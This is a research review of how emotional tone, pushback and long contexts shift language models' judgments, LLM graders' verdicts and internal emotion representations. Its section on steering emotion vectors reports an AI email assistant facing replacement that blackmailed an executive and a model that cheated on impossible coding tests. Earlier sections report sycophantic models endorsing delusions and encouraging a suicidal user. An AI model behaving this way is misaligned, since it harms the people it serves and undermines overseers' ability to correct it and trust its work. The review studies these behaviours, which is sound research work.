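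The results section and the abstract contradict each other. According to the results, anger lowered the emphasis on the public interest from 3.36 to 2.65, and blame lowered the emphasis on the company's interest from 1.78 to 1.08. According to the abstract, anger lowered the emphasis on the company's interest and blame raised the emphasis on the public interest. Neither of the overall tests across the four groups reached the usual threshold for significance. The reported standard deviation of the blame scores, 0.99, is impossible for an average of 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, so either the scorer used values below 1 or a figure is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that anger or blame changes ethical advice. It included a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, which most work in this area lacks, but it did not test whether any effect lasted after the emotional messages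 stopped.

### Pushback without an argument

A user who asks "Are you sure?" might know something the model doesn't, but the question is weak evidence at best that the answer is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without an argument turned correct factual answers into wrong ones, but neither these challenges nor asking the question again corrected wrong answers. The effect doesn't seem to weaken with repetition. *Who Flips?* (2026) cites several studies in which pressure from users had a stronger effect over multiple turns.

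Some of these studies have no baseline. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* describes a study that disputed ten models' answers in five different wordings but did not measure how often the answers changed without pressure.

Models also change their moral judgments when contradicted. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), models judged moral situations that included images, and a follow-up message then contradicted their judgment. On one dataset, accuracy fell for every model, significantly for all but one. On the other, it often rose, although most models still scored below 50%. This pattern would occur if models abandoned right and wrong judgments alike, since accuracy would fall where they were mostly right and could rise where they were mostly wrong.

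*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models give in to please the user. It presented moral dilemmas with the same kind of view labelled as the user's, another AI's or the model's own. No model moved further towards a view labelled as the user's than towards one labelled as its own. Models may therefore move towards a view largely because it is in the text, whoever holds it.

These results concern disagreement, which a user can express without displeasure. An irritated "No, that's useless" expresses both. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) varies how much reasoning a rebuttal contains and, in another test, words it informally, but informal users aren't necessarily upset. Researchers could isolate the effect of displeasure by comparing an irritated rejection with a calm one and with a neutral request to check the answer, each repeated for the same number of turns. Until someone does this,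 we won't know how much of the effect of repeated scolding comes from its tone.

### Changes of opinion over long contexts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions before and after a conversation or some reading. For moral dilemmas and safety questions, another model debated them or tried to persuade them for ten rounds. For political questions, they read long texts or researched a topic online. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied an opinion. In the table, the first number is the percentage of stated opinions that changed, and the second is the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column is for persuasion with factual information.

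| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
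| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Geng and colleagues found that emotional appeals were not much more persuasive than factual information. Persuasion that encouraged empathy changed 65.7% of GPT-5's stated opinions, somewhat fewer than factual information did. For the other three models, the two methods differed by at most about two percentage points. The study also found no significant difference between methods of persuasion in their effect on the models' actions.

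The comparison was with an empty context rather than a neutral conversation of equal length, so the percentages include any change due to length or chance. Chance must account for little of the change in GPT-5's stated political opinions, because only 1.7% of them changed after research. But its actions changed about as often after research (9.9%) as after reading (10.1%), and both figures could be largely random variation. For the debates, Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which models disagreed, and models may change their answers to such questions more easily than to most.

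In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, Grok 4 changed 83% to 90% of its opinions after reading conservative texts with the sentences most relevant to each political question blanked out, and 77% to 90% after reading only those sentences. They argue that the general framing of a long text changes opinions more than specific information does, but the experiment doesn't show this, because either part of the text was enough to change most of the model's opinions.

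Stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. The researchers asked the final question immediately afterwards and leave open whether the changes fade.

Samanta and colleagues controlled the information better. They revealed disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" piece by piece to models that either only read the pieces or talked with a simulated poster who supplied them. Conversation persistently biased the models in the poster's favour, compared with reading the same evidence. In a similar test with patients' symptoms, conversation made the models worse at judging how urgent the case was.

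Samanta and colleagues compared neutral posters with ones who conceded fault or defended themselves, and report that the poster's manner may not significantly alter the final verdict. But posters who conceded fault got more reassurance, and defensive ones got more sympathy relative to the other person in the dispute. A user could easily mistake a sympathetic reply for a favourable verdict. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

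### Drift in emotional conversations

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for changes in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded this activity when each model answered as the usual assistant and when it played other roles, such as a hermit or a ghost. They used the difference to measure how assistant-like the model was at any point in a conversation.

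They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual manner in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The coding conversations were emotionally neutral and similar in length, so length alone can't explain the drift. But they differed from the therapy-like conversations in subject as well as emotional tone, and the models also drifted in the philosophical conversations, where the user wasn't in distress.

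The drift seems to fade when the subject changes. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. In one example, Qwen was playing an information broker involved in insider trading, and practical questions gradually brought it back to its usual range. Someone who turns from a painful confession to a spreadsheet problem may therefore get a fairly normal answer. However, the Qwen example involved role-play, and a confession can still affect the answer through its content.

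The drift can be dangerous while an emotional conversation continues. When a simulated user was cutting off other people, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". Llama encouraged another user who spoke of leaving the world behind. When the researchers limited the drift and replayed the same user messages, the replies gently suggested contact with other people. This suggests the drift contributed to the harm, at least in these cases. But the researchers did not test ordinary judgments, such as moral verdicts or grades, and none of the three models was among the strongest at the time.

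### Users who are distressed or deluded

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models suggest outside help when a user is in danger. Another model played users whose distress grew over 16 turns until they talked about harming themselves or others. In half of the matched conversations, the user also had a delusion, such as that the chatbot was a god. Both halves began with the same calm turns.

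In the last, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B recommended professional or other support at least once in 66% of conversations with users who were only distressed, but in 22% of those with deluded users. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 37% and 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B recommended support more often when the user was deluded. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with more than half for the three smallest models.

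The failing models recognized the user's distress. When the researchers asked them to assess it, they rated it as at least moderate in nearly all the dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. The two kinds of conversation differed in what the user claimed to be true. In the deluded conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to suggest help. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect differences between models, since some are both more prone to accept such premises and less likely to suggest help. Models that comforted the user also suggested help less often, but this was true in both kinds of conversation, so comfort alone doesn't explain why delusion made such a difference.

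The control in this study is a distressed conversation rather than a neutral one, so the study isolates the effect of the delusion, not the distress. A neutral control would add little, because a calm user needs no referral. In the conversations that contained only distress, the models suggested help more often as the user's state got worse, which is how a model should respond when emotion is informative. How fast the distress grew made no clear difference. Every conversation ended at its most dangerous point, so the study can't show how the models would have treated a user who later calmed down.

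## Language models as graders and reviewers

Many language models now grade text they didn't write, often another model's output. The emotion is then in the text under review and need not come from the user. Its effect on the grade varies widely between experiments. In one, an emotional tone made recent models reject the better of two answers about 70% of the time, while in another, a change of style moved the average grade by less than 0.2 points.

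### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual procedures. In scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question, labelled A and B, and names the better one.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a typical scoring prompt that contains the question, the answer and a description of what deserves each mark from 1 to 5, and tells the judge to write feedback before giving the mark. They found that the marks depend on details that have nothing to do with the answer. Listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's marks, and replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18% to 20%. Li and colleagues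 did not subtract the changes that would occur if an identical prompt were rerun, although they ran the judges at a setting that removes most random variation. An effect of tone has to be fairly large to stand out from changes of this size.

Developers average judges' scores over many questions to rank models on a benchmark. In training, a score can serve as the reward, the number a model learns to increase. Schools can use judges to mark essays. Companies also have a judge score one model's output before it goes to the next step of a process. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network control room where an AI assistant suggests repairs and a judge scores each suggestion before anyone applies it.

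### Tone in a comparison of two answers

Ye and colleagues created CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in LLM judges. Each test changes an answer or an instruction in a way that should not affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict changes. For the sentiment test, a model rewrites an answer in an emotional tone without changing its content. In their illustration, two answers disagree about whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. The frustrated version of one begins with "Regrettably" and includes the phrase "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

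CALM's six judges are now old, but Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated the test in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, using two of CALM's LLM judges and five from 2026, though not the strongest available. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. These cost far less than LLM judges, so they could make automated judging much more common.

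The test has 150 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each, both with the correct result but one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then rewrote every answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful), with instructions to keep the length and conclusion the same. One angry answer, to a question about the prices of two cars, begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges saw one rewritten answer next to one original. They were told to use criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy and to ignore the answers' order and length, but their instructions did not mention tone.

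The table gives the percentage of verdicts in favour of the clearer answer, averaged over the four tones.

| Judge | Both answers original | Emotion in the clearer answer | Emotion in the less clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 38 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 99 |
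| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 30 | 99 |
| Decision models (median of eight) | 99 | 42 | 100 |

The judges heavily penalized an emotional tone in the clearer answer. The same tone made almost no difference in the less clear answer, because the judges were already rejecting that answer. A test that altered only the weaker answers would therefore have wrongly suggested that tone doesn't affect these judges.

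All four tones distorted the verdicts of LLM judges. When the clearer answer had a cheerful tone, the median 2026 judge flipped 44% of its verdicts. A sad tone flipped 75%, a fearful one 76% and an angry one 80%. The noise floor for these judges was below 3%. The problem has not faded with newer models, unlike the well-known bias caused by answer order. Swapping the order of the two answers changed many verdicts of the 2024 judges but hardly affects the 2026 judges.

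### Whether the judges were wrong

These figures show judges rejecting the clearer of two correct answers, not endorsing a false one. The 2026 judges also responded to errors of substance. When the researchers replaced the clearer answer's reasoning with nonsense, the judges switched to the other answer in 89% to 97% of cases. The sentiment test compared the effect of tone with that of a modest difference in clarity, and tone usually had the larger effect.

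An emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and a judge can then reasonably prefer the other answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not test a neutral paraphrase for comparison. Their padding test gives a rough estimate of the effect of rewriting alone. When GPT-4-Turbo added redundant phrases to the clearer answers, the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 85%. Emotional rewriting lowered it to 30%. Rewriting alone therefore probably explains only part of the loss. However, padding is not very similar to an angry outburst, and only people's judgments of the same answers could show how much clarity the emotional versions lost.

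Whether tone should affect a verdict depends on what the judge is supposed to reward. Tone can be part of the quality of an answer written for a person, but it is incidental if the judge is only checking the mathematics. Someone who asks about the price of a car does not want to be insulted, so a judge that considers helpfulness has good reason to mark down the angry answer. A flip rate of 44% for cheerfulness is harder to defend.

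### Tone when a judge scores one answer

Milder changes have much smaller effects on single marks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, altered answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had language models score them from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84, the "positive" versions 6.01 and the "negative" versions 5.77. Six computer science students compared 250 pairs of original and altered answers and found them equally good on average.

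However, a model made the positive version by adding a few objective, neutral and scholarly terms, so the small bonus is for sounding academic, not for warmth. The bonus was largest on a benchmark of common misconceptions, at 0.34, and close to zero on school mathematics, at 0.02. Xu and colleagues also located biases of this kind in the judges' internal activity, but their behavioural results alone show that small changes in wording do not always have large effects.

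Gao and colleagues come closer to testing politeness. They define tone bias as a judge's tendency to give higher scores to positive, agreeable or empathic wording. For each of 50 questions, GPT-4o rewrote a good answer eleven times, adding a different bias each time. Six judges (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller models trained for judging) then scored the versions from 1 to 10. Almost all the altered versions scored lower than the originals on average. Gao and colleagues give no separate figure for tone, so the study offers little support for the idea that judges reward politeness, and it doesn't measure whether they penalize it.

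The selection of answers also limits the study, because Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9 out of 10, which would remove any version it scored low. Yet in the main test, GPT-4o gave the versions with factual errors an average of 4.00. Different scoring instructions may explain this gap, and if so, the instructions affected the scores more than most of the biases did.

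Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs could produce different results even if tone had the same effect in both. A judge that would mark two answers 7.2 and 7.0 has to choose one of them in a comparison, so a shift of 0.3 in one mark can reverse the verdict. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, emotional tone in the clearer answer flipped even confident verdicts, so close calls are not the whole explanation. The difference is more likely to come from how heavily the answers were rewritten, since adding a few scholarly terms changes an answer much less than writing it in despair. Having a judge score the emotional rewrites one at a time would show how much depends on the comparison itself.

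Students may also plead with the grader. Hardship stories barely affected the grade appeals in Chun and Elkins' experiment, but those appeals were decided by written rules, and marking an essay's argument takes more judgment. An essay can also use emotion for a purpose. A personal essay about a death in the family should move its reader, but a closing plea for a pass should not affect the mark.

An author's angry rebuttal to an AI reviewer may also contain a good argument, which could change the review on its own. A fair test would compare angry and calm rebuttals that make the same argument.

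### Earlier scores and revision labels

A model's marks can also depend on information in the prompt about earlier marks. This effect doesn't come from emotion, since nobody in the prompt expresses a feeling, but it matters here because real review processes often include both earlier marks and expressed emotion.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM judges score 20 answers of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The plain version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. A second version labeled the answer as a revision. The full version added the attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4. The answer was the same in all three versions.

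The table compares the full version with the plain one. The first column gives the shift in score, and the second gives the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift in score | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
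| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The shift was distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, and the two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. The effect was much weaker for code reviews (−0.05 on average) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (about −0.3). All the judges predate 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

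In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that a person has just seen, and it only partly describes these results. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 in the plain version, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with an earlier score. It hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the judge seems to have reacted to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. For one summary, however, its mark did rise with the earlier score. The full version also adds an attempt number, and the researchers didn't test a version with an irrelevant number in the same place, so they can't say which part of the added information caused the shift.

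An earlier score can be relevant. If a competent reviewer gave the last draft 2 out of 5, a careful colleague might look harder for faults in the next one. Here the score was random, but the prompt presented it as real, and the judges had no way to know otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that the marks were not independent, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats them as independent. It does not show that the judges reasoned badly from what they were told.

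Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages, correctly labelled by people, from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old label and the revision details. For messages the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 adopted the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it had previously judged correctly.

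A warning to disregard the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages that had been labelled correctly. On a summary, the same kind of warning did not reduce the shift, and instructions to analyse the answer step by step made it larger (−0.63 instead of −0.43). The direct remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt when the process allows it.

Other people's opinions can also change a model's marks. When Xu and colleagues added a note to some answers saying that most reviewers had found them unhelpful, the marks Llama-3.1-8B gave fell by 1.56 points on average, far more than with any change of style. A note saying that most reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the marks, by about half a point.

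### How a small bonus for style reverses a ranking

Suppose two systems answer the same kind of question, and a perfect judge would give system A an average of 7.0 and system B an average of 6.8. The language model grading them adds 0.3 points for warmth, and only B writes warmly. The model therefore gives A an average of 7.0 and B an average of 7.1, which ranks the worse system first.

In general, if $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the true qualities and $b$ is the bonus for B's style, the judge measures a lead for A of

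$$(q_A - q_B) - b = 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1.$$

Adding more questions does not correct the ranking, because it reduces only the random error in the averages. The bonus is present in every one of B's marks, so it does not average out. Suppose single marks vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 independent marks for each system, A still has about a 32% chance of coming first by luck. With 1,000 the chance falls to 7%, and with 10,000 it is about one in a million. A larger benchmark therefore makes the wrong ranking more likely, and its narrower margins of error make that ranking look more trustworthy.

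A panel of several judges helps only if their biases differ, and even that is not always enough. What matters is the average bonus across the panel, which has to be below 0.2 for A to come first:

| Bonuses the three judges add for warmth | Average bonus | Measured lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

Gao and colleagues recommend panels of diverse models because one judge's bias toward politeness can offset another's bias toward plain facts. That works if developers can find judges with opposite biases, but the evidence on this isn't encouraging. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, all seven LLM judges, from four companies, shifted against the emotional answer, and they tended to do so on the same questions. When tone flipped one 2026 LLM judge's verdict, it flipped another's 81% of the time, compared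 with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Adding decision models to the panel would add little variety, since their verdicts flipped on largely the same questions.

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are unbiased. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale for rating how positive or toxic a text is. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.97 and 0.96 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement). Such agreement could mean that the judges are all correct or that they all make the same mistake.

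The direction of the bias in this example is hypothetical. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized emotion, and a penalty can reverse a ranking just as easily. If the better system is warmer and the judge deducts 0.3 points for warmth, a lead of 0.2 again becomes a deficit of 0.1. The direction could also depend on the task, because a reply to someone in mourning needs more warmth than an algebra solution.

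### Training on a judge's scores

A judge's bias misleads people who read its rankings, and it also changes models trained on its scores. In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If two answers are equally good, the judge's 0.3 bonus for warmth always puts the warmer one ahead. The model therefore becomes warmer, although no one asked for warmth and the answers got no better.

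The size of the change depends on how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. A standard training objective balances the reward against a penalty for moving away, with a strength $\beta$. If $p_0$ is the share of warm answers before training and $p$ the share at the optimum, and warm and plain answers are equally good, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

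With $b = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a warm answer rise by a factor of about 20. A model that wrote warmly 10% of the time would then do so 69% of the time. A penalty of the same size would reduce the share from 10% to about half a percent, so a judge that penalizes emotion would train a model to sound flat.

The same calculation shows how training can lower quality. If a warm answer is 0.2 points worse than a plain one, the judge still scores it 0.1 points higher, so training makes it more likely relative to the better answer. The judge prefers the plain answer only when the warm one is more than 0.3 points worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained on warm replies made more factual errors, which suggests that the lost quality might include accuracy, although their models learned from examples and not from a judge's scores.

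Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 50 high-scoring answers. One set of answers was clean, and the other contained a mixture of biases, of which tone was only one. Two judges then scored both models on new questions and disagreed about which was better. GPT-4o gave the model trained on clean answers 8.86 and the one trained on biased answers 8.46. JudgeLM, an open model trained for judging, gave the clean one 8.51 and the biased one 8.57. That difference of 0.06 could easily be chance, though it went the same way with 10 and with 30 training answers. On two harder benchmarks JudgeLM scored the clean model higher, so it doesn't consistently favor biased answers.

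A reward can also be more sensitive to tone than a verdict is. A developer might set an answer's reward to a decision model's probability that it is the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone often moved this probability by more than 0.10 without reversing the verdict. When they repeated a prompt unchanged, the typical decision model's probability moved by only 0.003. A developer who checks only whether verdicts flip would miss the shifts caused by tone, but they would still affect training.

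Many developers use a reward model instead, which is usually a language model that returns a single score for one answer. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of CALM's nine tests need two answers side by side. The sentiment test is one of the four that would work with a single answer, so developers could use its rewritten answers to check a reward model before using it in training.

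### Reviewing long records of other models' work

Developers also use models to review other models' work. A coding model may work for hours and leave a long record, and the reviewing model decides whether the result is acceptable or whether something went wrong along the way. The record can contain apologies after failed tests, expressions of frustration and messages from an irritated user.

The findings about history apply most directly here. A new review is not independent of an earlier approval or rejection in the record, and the experiment with marketing messages suggests that a reviewer will correct fewer errors when it can see the earlier verdict. The findings about panels probably apply too. Reviewers built on similar models are likely to miss the same things, so three approvals may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

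Whether tone has the same effects on a reviewer reading a long record is much less certain. The emotional answers in CALM's test are short and emotional throughout. In a record of many thousands of words, a few frustrated lines among the commands and test results could have little effect, or they could affect how the reviewer reads everything after them. CALM's judges also compared the quality of two answers, while a reviewer often has to decide whether a single record contains a breach of the rules. Chun and Elkins' results suggest that written criteria would make that decision steadier, at least where the facts are easy to find.

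Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. LLM judges gave emotional answers lower scores, but in Saim and Jiang's moral stories, remorse tended to make an act more acceptable. A model reviewer might treat an apologetic record as poor work or as a sign of good intentions, perhaps depending on its instructions. A developer could test this by adding apologies or complaints to records whose correct verdict is known, with neutral passages added for comparison.

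Some of the emotion in a record is informative. If a model writes that it is worried a command will delete someone's files and then runs it anyway, that statement shows it had recognized the risk. A reviewer that ignored every expression of feeling would miss that evidence.

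## What happens inside the model

Most experiments on tone compare a model's input with its output, so they can't show how an angry sentence leads to a lower mark. Possibly, models represent emotions internally and these representations influence their answers. There is strong evidence that models represent emotions, and moderate evidence that artificially changing the representations changes behaviour. There is very little evidence so far that an ordinary user's tone changes a model's judgments through these representations.

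### How researchers extract an emotion vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and computes 4,608 numbers per token at each one. Each list specifies a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion.

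Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work for Anthropic, which makes the model. Their method has four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. In each story a character feels the emotion, but the text doesn't name it.
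2. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged this over all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be clear by then.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which it varied most, and removed those directions from every vector. This reduces the influence of things unrelated to emotion, such as topic or sentence structure.

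If $\bar h_e$ is the average activity for emotion $e$, $\bar h$ the average over all emotions, and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ the neutral directions, then

$$u_e = \bar h_e - \bar h, \qquad v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k,$$

and $v_e$ is the emotion vector. Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough neutral directions to account for half of the variation in the neutral dialogues. To see how active a vector is at some point in a text, they measured how far the model's activity there points in the vector's direction.

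### Changing only the dose of a drug

To test whether the vectors respond only to emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. They measured the vectors immediately before the model's reply. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

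In another version, a cheerful user reports feeling great and asks for more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, and the difference was largest just before the reply. The model also represents phrases about feeling and not feeling an emotion similarly in its early layers but differently in its later ones.

These tests are good evidence that the vectors represent meaning as well as wording. They also show why an active vector is hard to interpret. The "afraid" vector can become active either because a user sounds frightened or because the facts are frightening, so its activity alone doesn't show whether the model is responding to incidental or informative emotion.

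### Steering the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors influence choices. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. From the choices they calculated Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. An activity gains points when the model prefers it to another, and gains more when the other has a high score. On the usual scale, an activity that leads another by $d$ points should win a share of

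$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their comparisons. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

Next they steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activations while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against an unsteered activity that had been equally popular, an activity steered with "blissful" would win about 77% of the time, and one steered with "hostile" would win about 15%.

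The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. Before any steering, some vectors were more active on activities the model liked, and others on activities it disliked. This pattern closely predicted the effect of steering (correlation 0.85). The match is more convincing than either large effect alone because it connects the vectors' ordinary activity with the effect of changing it.

However, the steering was strong. The added vector was half as large as the model's typical internal activity at those layers, and a cheerful sentence from a user might change that activity much less. The experiment also measured choices between activities, not moral verdicts or grades.

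### Sycophancy, harshness and cheating

Emotion vectors also affect how readily the model agrees with users. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in conversations where a user makes an unlikely claim or presses the model to change its answer. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. Steering away from them reduced it but made the model harsher, with more unnecessary criticism. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, but the effect on sycophancy varied with the strength of the steering.

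In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested testing the belief with a dated, witnessed painting. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the typical activity, the model called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". When they subtracted the same vector, it rejected the belief more bluntly. When they subtracted "calm" instead, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

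The "loving" vector was also active without steering, in the most agreeable parts of the model's replies. This fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that warmth training makes models more sycophantic, though nobody has shown that the training works through this vector.

The effects on misconduct were large. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% with it added.

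Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so dividing emotions into pleasant and unpleasant is too coarse here, as it was for moral verdicts. In a published example, the model cheated with the "desperate" vector added, but its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. Readers therefore can't rely on the wording of an answer to tell whether one of these representations influenced it.

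A steering effect doesn't prove that a vector works through the concept it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that vectors for two rival ethical frameworks had much the same effect in three open models, which implies that each controls something the frameworks share. The paper's vectors for two different tones were not interchangeable, which is mildly reassuring for emotion vectors. It is also mildly reassuring that the "desperate" and "calm" vectors pushed Claude in opposite directions, since a general disruption of the model would not do that.

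### What "state" can mean

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. People who receive terrible news, by contrast, usually stay sad for a while, even if they then read something cheerful. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors follow the character's emotions during the story and may return to Claude's own at the end.

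The active vectors can also change between speakers. When an excited user filled a message with exclamation marks, the "calm" vector was inactive on the message but active on the model's even-toned reply. The model has one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other person. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the user and assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

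Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood. They created dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but may hide it or talk about something else, and trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. Its accuracy across 15 emotions ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers don't rule out a lasting state that their methods would miss.

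A model can still behave consistently over a conversation without a lasting mood, because its attention mechanism lets it draw on its earlier activity when relevant. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is afraid, the vectors for calm or fear become active again each time the text returns to the matching friend. A language model's "state" may therefore be little more than the conversation so far, with earlier anger affecting a later answer because the angry text is still in the input. If so, deleting that text should remove the effect, while changing the subject should weaken it only to the extent that the earlier emotion becomes irrelevant. This fits the evidence on therapy-like conversations, where the latest message predicted a model's manner better than its earlier manner did. GPT-4 could also score high on "anxiety" after traumatic stories without having a lasting mood.

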